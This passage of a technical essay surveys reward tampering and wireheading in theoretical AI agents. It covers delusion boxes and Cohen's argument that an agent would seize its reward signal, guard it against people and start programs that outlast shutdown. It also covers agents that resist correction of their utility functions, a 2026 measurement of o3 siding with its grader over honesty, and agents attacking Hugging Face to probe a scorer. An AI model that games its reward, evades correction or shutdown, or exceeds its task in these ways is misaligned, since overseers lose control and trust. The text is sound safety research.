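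An agent that has to keep its code and its delusion box intact has a reason to act against anyone who might interfere with them. This makes it more worrying than an agent that only feeds itself pleasant percepts, which might be useless but harmless. Its designers also cannot get it to return to its intended task by offering more reward, since it already receives the maximum.

However, a survival agent is not especially good at surviving. An environment could delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restore it. The reasoning Orseau used to show that AIXI stops exploring also shows that this agent eventually stops taking action 0 for good. If that action later became harmless, or even revealed how to avoid a greater danger, the agent would never find out.

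The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it cannot choose informative actions once another program has replaced it. But survival alone does not give it high utility. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. This agent needs to survive to keep gaining utility, but it would gain none by staying in a predictable place. It therefore still has a reason to explore, though more cautiously than an agent that nothing could damage.

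### Noise and knowledge

The original knowledge-seeking agent works properly only in deterministic environments. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proves that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizons, meaning that it comes to explore as well as possible by its own measure. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he acknowledges that in a noisy world the agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he says could fairly be called self-delusion too.

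This happens because the agent values percepts it could not predict, whether or not they teach it anything. Suppose it can watch a fair coin being tossed or look at a switch that it believes is up with probability 90%. Entropy, a standard measure of average surprise, is 1 bit for each toss and about 0.47 bits for the first look at the switch. After that look, the agent knows the switch's position, but each toss is still unpredictable, so an agent that seeks surprise watches the coin forever.

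The remedy is to value changes in the agent's beliefs. Let $w$ be the weights that the agent gives to the possible environments, and let $H(w)$ be their entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about which environment is true. The information gained from a percept $e$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = H(w) - H(w \mid e),$$

the uncertainty before the percept minus the uncertainty after it. The average gain that the agent expects is

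$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the predictions of environment $\nu$ differ from those of the mixture $\xi$. An agent that already knows the coin is fair has an expected gain of zero from watching it, because every environment it considers gives heads the same probability. Looking at the switch still has an expected gain of 0.47 bits.

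Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, build an agent called KL-KSA on this idea. They show that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee. A delusion box that tosses coins would not attract KL-KSA once the agent knew what the box did.

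KL-KSA also avoids traps it could never escape, because it maximizes how much it learns rather than how well it predicts. An agent in a trap where every percept is the same can predict its future perfectly, but it no longer learns about anything outside the trap.

### Whether knowledge is a suitable goal

Ring and Orseau think that the knowledge-seeker may be the most promising of their four agents as a basis for general AI, because only this agent behaves as its designers intended when it has a delusion box. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other agents. A designer who rewards a robot for cleaning uses the reward as a stand-in for a clean floor, and a delusion box lets the robot get the reward without cleaning. A designer who asks only for knowledge has no further purpose that the agent could fail to serve.

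Orseau presents the agent's independence as an advantage, since it needs no teacher to set its tasks or hand out rewards. For most practical purposes this is a serious drawback. Nobody can direct such an agent to clean a floor or cure a disease unless that happens to be the most informative thing it can do. Hibbard objects that its utility function and weights are very specialised, and he looks for a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different goals. (A later section examines his proposal, which computes utility from a model of the world.)

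Seeking knowledge also does not make an agent safe for people. KL-KSA avoids traps because they would end its own learning, but an experiment that injures someone else can still be informative. The agent places more value on observing a disease whose course it cannot yet predict than one it understands, and its utility function gives no weight to the patients' suffering.

Adding a reward for useful work would give the agent a purpose, but it would also bring back the incentive to rewrite its own percepts. BayesExp, which pursues both reward and knowledge, could discover a delusion box while exploring. When it returned to maximising reward, it would have the same reason to use the box as any other reward-seeker.

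## Agents that must infer what their reward depends on

A delusion box matters only to an agent that believes in it, and Ring and Orseau assumed that their reward-seeking agent had explored enough to do so. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain how an agent could form this belief. An agent that has to learn its goal from a reward signal cannot tell from ordinary experience whether the reward depends on the state of the world or on the signal itself. They argue that a capable agent would experiment to find out, and that the result would give it a reason to take control of the signal.

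### Two models of one reward

In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number that the camera reads. The designers hope that the agent will improve the world, since this raises the number. The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two models fit its experience:

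- In the **intended model**, $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ (for "distal"), the reward is the number on the box.
- In the **signal model**, $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ (for "proximal"), the reward is the number that the camera reads.

As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, the two numbers are the same. Each percept then has the same probability under both models, so the odds between the models never change.

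An experiment can distinguish the intended model from the signal model. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The intended model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the signal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1 because the equipment delivers whatever the camera reads. The test can therefore refute the intended model but never the signal model.

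A second camera or a guard would not remove the problem, because the reward must still reach the agent through some last physical step, such as a number in a computer's memory. There is always a model in which the reward depends on that step alone. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from what it refers to. People may send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them. In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen argues that richer feedback, such as comparisons between actions, has the same weakness.

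### Why the agent would run the test

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by working as intended. Testing costs it one step's reward if the intended model is true. If the signal model is true, the agent gets 1 during the test and at every later step, since it can leave the paper in place. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, the test is worthwhile if the probability $P$ of the signal model satisfies

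$$P > \frac{0.6}{0.4\,n + 0.6}.$$

With two steps left, the agent tests only if $P$ is above 43%, but with 1,000 steps left the threshold drops to 0.15%. The agent can have good reason to try the signal model even if it considers the model very unlikely, because it benefits at every remaining step if the model is correct.

### From a sheet of paper to a conflict with people

After the test, the agent's future reward depends only on whether the camera keeps reading 1. Somebody might take the paper away, repair the camera or cut the power. If the risk is one in a thousand per step, the signal has a 50% chance of failing within about 700 steps. Guarding the equipment lowers the risk, and more energy and materials could lower it further. The agent has no other use for these resources, so it has no reason to leave any for people. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present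 a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving them none for growing food.

Switching the agent off might not help. Cohen points out that it could first start other programs to protect its reward, and these could keep running after the shutdown.

This part of the argument requires an agent that wants to tamper, plans far ahead, and can defeat people who try to stop it. A short-sighted agent would gain little from such a long project. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to pose this danger, except by helping to create more advanced AI.

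### The six assumptions

The argument has six numbered assumptions, and Cohen's essay estimates how likely each is to fail for some share of the very advanced agents people might run. His figures deliberately favour safety, so they are not his best guesses.

| | Assumption | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
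| 2 | An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| 3 | An advanced agent probably has no large built-in bias against the signal model | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| 4 | A test to separate the two models costs little according to both of them | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
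| 5 | If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than optimal one in a game, if winning is possible | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

The first four assumptions lead to tampering. The last two are that the agent can gain control of the signal and keep it when people resist.

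The argument depends heavily on Assumptions 3 and 4, because the agent never learns that the signal model is true if it dismisses that model or does not find a test worthwhile. Cohen also means Assumption 1 to imply that the agent deliberately studies where its reward comes from, and he regrets not making this clear. Critics who doubt that trained agents pursue reward at all reject this part of the argument.

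Designers can try to build agents that violate one of the assumptions. Keeping an agent's behaviour close to a human's could violate assumption 2. The pessimistic agents described in a later section also violate it. Cohen's BoMAI (Boxed Myopic AI) is designed to violate assumption 5. It seals the agent in with a human operator for each episode, and the episode ends if anything threatens the seal. One might then be able to prove that the agent cannot interfere with its reward before the episode ends.

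Cohen gives only a 10% chance that *every* dangerously advanced agent would violate at least one assumption. Adding other routes to survival, such as effective laws, brings the total to 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are personal judgements, mostly about politics and institutions, so the 39% is much less well supported than the reasoning about the two models.

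### A preference for simplicity

A bias towards simple hypotheses might favour the intended model. Cohen accepts this for an agent that has only ever seen chess positions, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and the memory cell that records the result.

The difference is probably smaller for an agent that works in the physical world, because it needs a model of the room, the box and the camera anyway to predict what it sees. The two models then differ mainly in which number counts as the reward. Cohen expects many advanced agents to start from ready-made models of the real world, which would already contain most of the necessary detail.

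The longer the agent's horizon, the larger the bias must be to prevent the test. If the signal model's program is $k$ bits longer, AIXI gives it $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the intended model. In the example with 1,000 steps left, AIXI would run the test if $k$ were 9 but not if it were 10. With a million steps left, it would run the test even if $k$ were 19. A difference of 100 bits would prevent the test for any realistic lifetime.

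Cohen replies that an agent with such a strong bias would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less competent. That is plausible in general, but a bias can also be narrow, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors are. To use a narrow bias for safety, a designer would need it to cover every way of interfering with the reward. An agent biased only against putting paper over the lens could still tamper with the cable behind it.

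### Tests that are costly or impossible

People could try to ensure that an agent must sacrifice a lot to experiment with its reward, but Cohen doubts that they could foresee and block every experiment that requires little sacrifice. Any minimum sacrifice would have to hold for every possible plan, including plans that no human has thought of. A short horizon works better, as the case with two steps left illustrates, but many users will want agents that plan for the long term.

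Sometimes no test is possible. Suppose an agent knows it will never see its reward again, and tries to maximise the reward it *would* receive if the signal still reached it. Both models then predict the same observations whatever the agent does, so it has nothing to gain from an experiment. Cohen's essay acknowledges that the original argument also needed to assume that a test exists, and excuses the omission by treating an impossible test as one with infinite cost.

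Such an agent should maximise the average over both models. Suppose it assigns each model a probability of one half, and the box shows 0.6. Putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera is then worth $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. If the agent also improves the world until the box shows 0.9, the total rises to 0.95. It therefore both protects the paper and works on the world. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither goal can outweigh the other just by having enormous rewards.

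The outcome is less reassuring if the two goals compete for the same resources, or if the agent starts out nearly sure of the signal model. If it gives the intended model a 1% chance, raising the box's value from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 0.003 to its expected reward. Such an agent also gives up the chance to learn more about what people want.

Cohen thinks a related design from Tom Everitt's 2018 thesis may be more promising. Everitt's agent learns only from the rewards it believes it would have seen under a fixed policy that people know to be safe. That policy never interferes with the signal, so the agent's initial odds between the two models do not change.

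### What follows for AIXI

AIXI maximises the reward it receives, by definition. For AIXI the two models are therefore two environments in its mixture, which make different predictions about the number that will arrive if it covers the lens. It has no separate question about what the reward was supposed to mean. (An agent that stops seeing its reward but still pursues it needs a different utility function, a subject for the next section.)

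The definition also satisfies the first two assumptions, because AIXI considers every computable hypothesis and its planning accounts for the value of information. The third assumption depends on the reference machine, and the others depend on the environment and what the agent can do in it.

The theory implies that AIXI will take control of its reward whenever it expects this to yield more reward than anything else it could do. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the stronger claim that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. The theory does not support this. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may do nothing at all, and if its actions can only move chess pieces, it may have no way to reach its reward channel.

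Agents other than AIXI also search directly for reward. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* notes that Monte Carlo tree search does this, and that programs like AlphaGo combine it with learned heuristics. MC-AIXI-CTW also plans with Monte Carlo tree search. But a Go program simulates only the board, so its search cannot find a plan that involves the computer it runs on.

### Whether training produces agents that seek reward

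Turner's main argument is about policy gradient methods, which train an agent without having it search for reward. A neural network chooses actions, and when a reward follows, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make similar choices more likely. This procedure does not require the network to represent reward or to choose actions in order to obtain it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time the robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognising trash and grasping it. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made to get reward. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change the robot's goals and leave the trash on the floor.

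Turner argues that training which selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who try to maximise their fitness. Selection also cannot distinguish between things that always occur together. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

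In a comment on Turner's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour seeking reward. The neuroscience and AI researcher Steve Byrnes describes how this might not happen. An agent might come to value the task early on, and later deliberately avoid the experiences that would teach it to value reward instead.

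Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, finds Byrnes's story plausible if reward and task differ during training only when the agent seizes the reward channel, since the agent can avoid doing that. The story is less plausible if small differences are everywhere, as when an agent can nearly always score slightly better by working out what its human judge will like.

Cohen replies that a very capable agent must be able to do well at, for example, a series of unfamiliar video games with 50 attempts at each. To do so, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, test its ideas and then do whatever raises the score. Cohen calls this deliberate reward optimisation, whatever the agent's deeper motive, and expects an agent that has learned the strategy to find it useful elsewhere.

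The example shows that some tasks require an agent to investigate what produces reward, but not that the agent will pursue reward everywhere or at the expense of its other goals. One critic compares the agent to a monk who understands that narcotics would feel rewarding and still declines them. Cohen answers that people have innate drives and so are poor evidence about agents that get all their goals from reward. But current language models do not get all their goals from reward either, since they first learn from large amounts of text, and Turner says he has not analysed that case. He also restricts his argument to policy gradient methods and expects trained agents to care about reward to some extent, though not primarily.

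### Evidence from trained systems

Ordinary tests cannot show whether a trained model seeks reward, because serving the user and pleasing the grader usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate these motives by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards a behaviour while the developer or users prefer the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. If both copies do what they believe the grader rewards, beliefs about reward are driving their behaviour.

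This was applied to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking its promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew over the run.

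This fits Christiano's prediction better than the view that training rarely makes reward a goal. The results cover only the kinds of task that Højmark and colleagues tested, and the method cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other goal. Following a grader's preferences is also much less extreme than seizing control of the grader.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. The incident shows that trained agents can go far outside their task to learn how they are scored,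 but it doesn't show that they value a high score for its own sake or would try to secure it forever.

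## Utility computed from a model of the world

An agent whose utility depends on its percepts can increase that utility by controlling them. Several researchers have therefore proposed that utility should depend on what the agent believes about the world. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. Watching a film changes what he sees, but he knows films are make-believe, so it does not change what he believes about the dogs.

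### From history to model to utility

Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first looks for the single most probable model of its environment. If $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that model $q$ gives to history $h$, and $|q|$ is the model's length in bits, the agent picks

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q\; P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}.$$

For the observations 1, 0, 1, a model that gives a 1 with probability 0.8 has $P(h \mid q) = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$, while a fair-coin model has 0.125. If the fair-coin model is even one bit shorter, the agent picks it.

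A model can have internal states that the agent infers without observing them, such as where the dogs are. In the second step, a function $u_q$ gives a utility to each possible sequence $z$ of internal states, and the agent averages over the sequences that fit its history:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

As in standard AIXI, bounded utilities and discounting ensure that expected utility exists.

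In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a variable that is either on or off. It keeps its value for four steps, then resets to on or off with equal probability. The agent normally observes the variable, but it can override its sensor and choose what it observes. At each step, the agent guesses the variable's next value and gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right.

If the agent keeps watching the sensor, it guesses right at three of every four steps and has an even chance at the fourth, so its average utility is $(3 + \tfrac12)/4 = 0.875$. If it overrides the sensor permanently, it can only guess at random and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If utility depended instead on whether the guess matched what the sensor shows, the agent could guess "on", make the sensor show "on", and get 1 at every step.

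The agent keeps its sensor working only because it needs the information. One look after each reset is enough, so it could override the sensor at the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard's other example is an environment that follows a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. He notes that in an environment without such randomness, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation. It would gain nothing from deluding itself but would also have no reason to avoid it, so if its model were slightly wrong, it might never find out.

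### What the designer has to know

The agent learns its model only once it is running, so the designer cannot write the utility function in terms of the model's internal states. In Hibbard's approach, the designer instead supplies a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm that searches the learned model for a match. In the switch example, the description is "the environment variable that is observed". A description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard acknowledges that the approach cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment, and that he has given examples rather than a general proof.

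*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out that a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still favour tampering with the agent's sensor. The sensor is part of the world, so a designer could define utility as the reward it reports. The incentive to tamper disappears if utility ignores the state of the sensor, because two actions that differ only in their effect on the sensor then have the same value.

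An agent can also satisfy a description in a way that nobody wanted. If utility depends on how satisfied people are, changing the people may be easier than improving their lives. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes evaluating what happens at one time by the values people hold at another, so that an agent that altered people's values next year would still have to satisfy the values they have today. But people sometimes change their values for good reasons, and a designer who fixes the earlier values needs another way to account for that.

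The approach also requires an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for errors that lead to bad predictions, but not for cases where the model predicts well and the algorithm has matched "John Smith" to the wrong part of it.

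### Learning which utility function is right

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent could start out unsure of its utility function and learn it from experience. The designer supplies a set of candidate functions $U$ and a rule $P(U \mid h)$ for how strongly each history supports each candidate. The agent evaluates a possible future history $h$ as

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

and takes the action with the highest average over the futures that might follow. It evaluates each future with the beliefs about utility that it would hold by then.

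*Value learners and wireheading* motivates this rule with a drone that can take a sandwich to a person's workplace or home. Suppose the drone thinks each place is equally likely to be the right one. A correct delivery has a utility of 1, and phoning the person first reduces utility by 0.1. Flying straight to either place has an expected utility of 0.5. Phoning first has an expected utility of 0.9, because the drone will then know where to go. If the drone evaluated every future with its present beliefs, each delivery would have an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the person said, and the call would appear only to reduce utility by 0.1.

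An agent of this kind may be able to influence what it learns. If the workplace is closer, the drone might pressure the person into saying "work". *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) shows when this is a problem for some types of agents, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The problem cannot arise if the agent derives both its predictions and its rule for interpreting evidence from a single probability distribution in which the right utility function does not depend on its actions. The drone would then treat an answer given under pressure as weak evidence of where the person wants the sandwich. But the designer would have to build in an accurate account of how pressure affects answers.

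### Reward as evidence about utility

In value reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, the reward is evidence about an unknown utility function. A person or program, such as a chess referee, observes the state $s$ of the world and issues a reward equal to its true utility. The agent may receive a different reward if it has tampered with its sensor. It has two sets of beliefs:

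- $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will *receive* reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effects of any tampering.
- $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. These probabilities also determine $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that the *true* utility of $s$ is $r$.

Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing has a utility of −1 and a 1/3 chance that it has a utility of 1. A neutral position has a utility of 0 either way. Losing on purpose is then worth $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it could lose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It interprets a reward of 1 in a lost position as proof that losing has a utility of 1, so it values this plan at 1 and loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, an agent that learns from reward in this way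 is equivalent to one that maximises reward.

Their constraint allows an action only if, in every state $s$ that might result from it,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r.$$

In a lost position with the sensor fixed at 1, $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1 but $C(1 \mid s)$ is 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to tamper with the sensor in this way. It is still allowed to lose with a working sensor, but losing is worth −1/3, so it chooses the neutral position.

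The constraint works because of Bayes' rule, by which the agent's belief in $u$ after receiving reward $r$ is $C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)/C(r \mid s)$. If $B$ and $C$ agree, averaging this over the rewards the agent expects gives

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(u)\, C(r \mid s, u) = C(u).$$

The agent therefore cannot expect any action to shift its belief towards an easier utility function. The value of an allowed action depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's present beliefs about their utility. The agent still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

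The designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering or detect tampering from the agent's internal representation. The constraint still allows some tampering. In the neutral position, the true utility is certainly 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint, though the agent gains nothing by breaking the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor: working, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. A reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

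This approach requires $B$ and $C$ to agree exactly whenever the sensor works. If they differ even slightly, the constraint also rules out honest actions and may leave the agent with no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating $C$ from $B$ in a few states where the designer knows that the sensor works. Two such states were enough in the simulation, which had ten possible utility functions and seven reward levels. They leave open how to do this for an infinite set of utility functions and whether approximate agreement would be enough. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

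If the set of candidate utility functions includes "utility is whatever the sensor reports", that function fits every reward the agent could receive, just as the signal model does for an agent that has to infer what its reward depends on. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that such functions could bring back the incentive to tamper unless they start with a small enough weight.

### Whether the agent would rewrite its utility function

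An agent that gains nothing by fooling its sensor might still edit its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that his agent would not do this if the environment cannot read or change the agent's program and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The agent evaluates any new policy with its present utility function. A new policy could be better only if it did better at some later step, but the original policy already chooses the best option at every step.

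Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They imagine a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface for entering moves. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent expects an average utility of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, but only 0.1, by its original utility function, if it rewrites itself and then plays carelessly.

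| Agent | Utility function it uses to evaluate the future | Foresees that it will play differently | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to doing so and might do it by accident. Agents like AIXI, which are designed on the assumption that their actions affect only the outside world, are typically ignorant in this sense.

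Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Hibbard's proof shows only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of the ignorant agent. The theorem of Everitt, Filan and colleagues assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. It also does not cover tampering with percepts, so a realistic agent could still hack the program that reports whether it has won.

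A realistic agent protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a correct one, so it resists designers who try to fix it. If it learns by replacing its utility function from time to time, it has a reason to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. Dewey's agents and value reinforcement learners have less reason to stop learning, because they evaluate the future using the beliefs about utility they will have after learning more.

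### Causal diagrams of tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compare many of these proposals using causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows the agent's decisions, its utility and the other relevant variables, with arrows for causal influence. The agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that variable to its utility. Such a chain makes the incentive possible but not certain.

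The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One parameter sets the reward for each diamond, and another sets the reward for each rock. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the parameters itself.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
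|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Makes both parameters positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its current settings, expecting later settings to change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by its current settings, planning as if its later actions would follow them too | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
| What the user really wants, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
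| Reward by the settings that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row is the realistic agent again. The agent in the third row accepts correction because, when it plans, it falsely assumes that it will keep pursuing its current goal. This assumption removes the chain of arrows from its decisions through its future settings to its utility. The drawback is that the agent will not protect its settings from accidents either.

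The agent that tries to learn what the user really wants has an incentive to get more information. This is usually good, but it might lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The agent also relies on the designer's assumptions about how corrections relate to the user's wishes. It never observes the true goal, so it cannot discover from its data that these assumptions are wrong.

All these results require that nothing else in the world reacts directly to the reward settings. For example, if other agents could read these settings, an agent might change its own to convince the others that it will cooperate.

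In a second version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Hibbard's proposal addresses this kind of tampering by making reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues add two conditions that his examples leave implicit.

The reward function has to match the way the predictive model represents beliefs. One model may represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from one model to the other but keeps the same reward function, its preferences reverse. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its present model and resist improvements to it. An agent that plans as if its model will stay the same does not have that incentive.

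The agent's beliefs must also track the real diamonds. Training a model to predict observations encourages this only if the diamonds can affect some future observation. In the grid, the agent can remove the pictures from the lens, so the diamonds' real positions still matter for prediction. If the pictures were permanent, a purely predictive model could stop representing the diamonds.

### When the model changes its basic objects

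An agent may also replace its entire model of the world with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its utility function refers to something the new model does not include. AIXI avoids this problem because its percepts are the same in every model, but it then has an incentive to control them.

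De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and giving it the average utility of those states. His method covers models that have finitely many states and share the same possible actions and percepts. It looks for two translations, one in each direction, that let either model imitate the other. Translating the present state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should predict the action's result in the new model. The translated states should also lead to similar percepts. De Blanc measures all the mismatches with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and searches for the translations that minimize their sum.

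His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best translation he found, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second, the fourth to the old third, and the middle square to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and every other square has a utility of 0. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the new second square would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

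The original goal is an easy case because the agent can tell from its percepts alone when it is at the right end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs.

A version of AIXI that computed utility from its models would need such translations from the start, because its mixture contains infinitely many programs that make the same predictions with different internal workings. The utility function would have to identify what represents the temperature, or John Smith, in each of them.

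Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when such a translation is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two distant regions of a gas. Each explains the connection between the regions with a hidden variable, and once its value is known, one region gives no further information about the other. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if each region alone determines hers. The condition is necessary because Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

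The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets this condition almost exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell show that approximate versions of their theorems hold. The goal in de Blanc's example could therefore survive the loss of the atoms that originally defined it, provided the old and new models make the same predictions about the two regions. A goal about one atom's position has no such guarantee, because the other region contains almost no information about it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes natural latents as a first answer to whether two models that make identical predictions must have translatable concepts.

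## Pessimistic agents that defer to mentors

Most proposals in the last section change what the agent maximises. Another group keeps reward as the goal but limits when the agent may pursue it. If the agent's plans look too risky, a mentor chooses the actions instead. The mentor can be a person or a program, as long as people trust it to act safely. The mentor also does the exploring, because an agent that keeps trying everything itself will eventually fall into any trap it can reach.

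### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The most recent of these designs is Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, a version of AIXI with different beliefs and a rule for handing over control. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, as usual, but the agent's universal mixture also includes environments that can give a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designers choose. The agent never receives such a reward, but it cannot rule out that doing something new will lead to one. The name refers to pay and benefits so good that an employee will not risk leaving. An agent used to good rewards similarly has a lot to lose.

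Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step from familiar work. A new scheme would bring 1 per step with probability 99.9%, and otherwise the worst possible reward, $-L$, forever. If $L = 0$, the scheme is worth 0.999 per step and the agent tries it. If $L = 1{,}000$, the scheme is worth $0.999 - 1 = -0.001$ and the agent stays with its familiar work. If $L = 100$, the scheme is worth 0.899 and the agent still tries it, so the designers have to make $L$ large enough to deter the agent from the risks they care about.

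A mentor takes over in two situations:

- **For safety**, whenever the value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower.
- **For exploration**, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$. The agent picks a mentor at random and lets it act for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of $t$.

At all other times, the optimiser, the part of the agent that maximises expected reward, chooses the action. It plans as if it would always stay in control, so preventing a handover does not increase the reward it expects.

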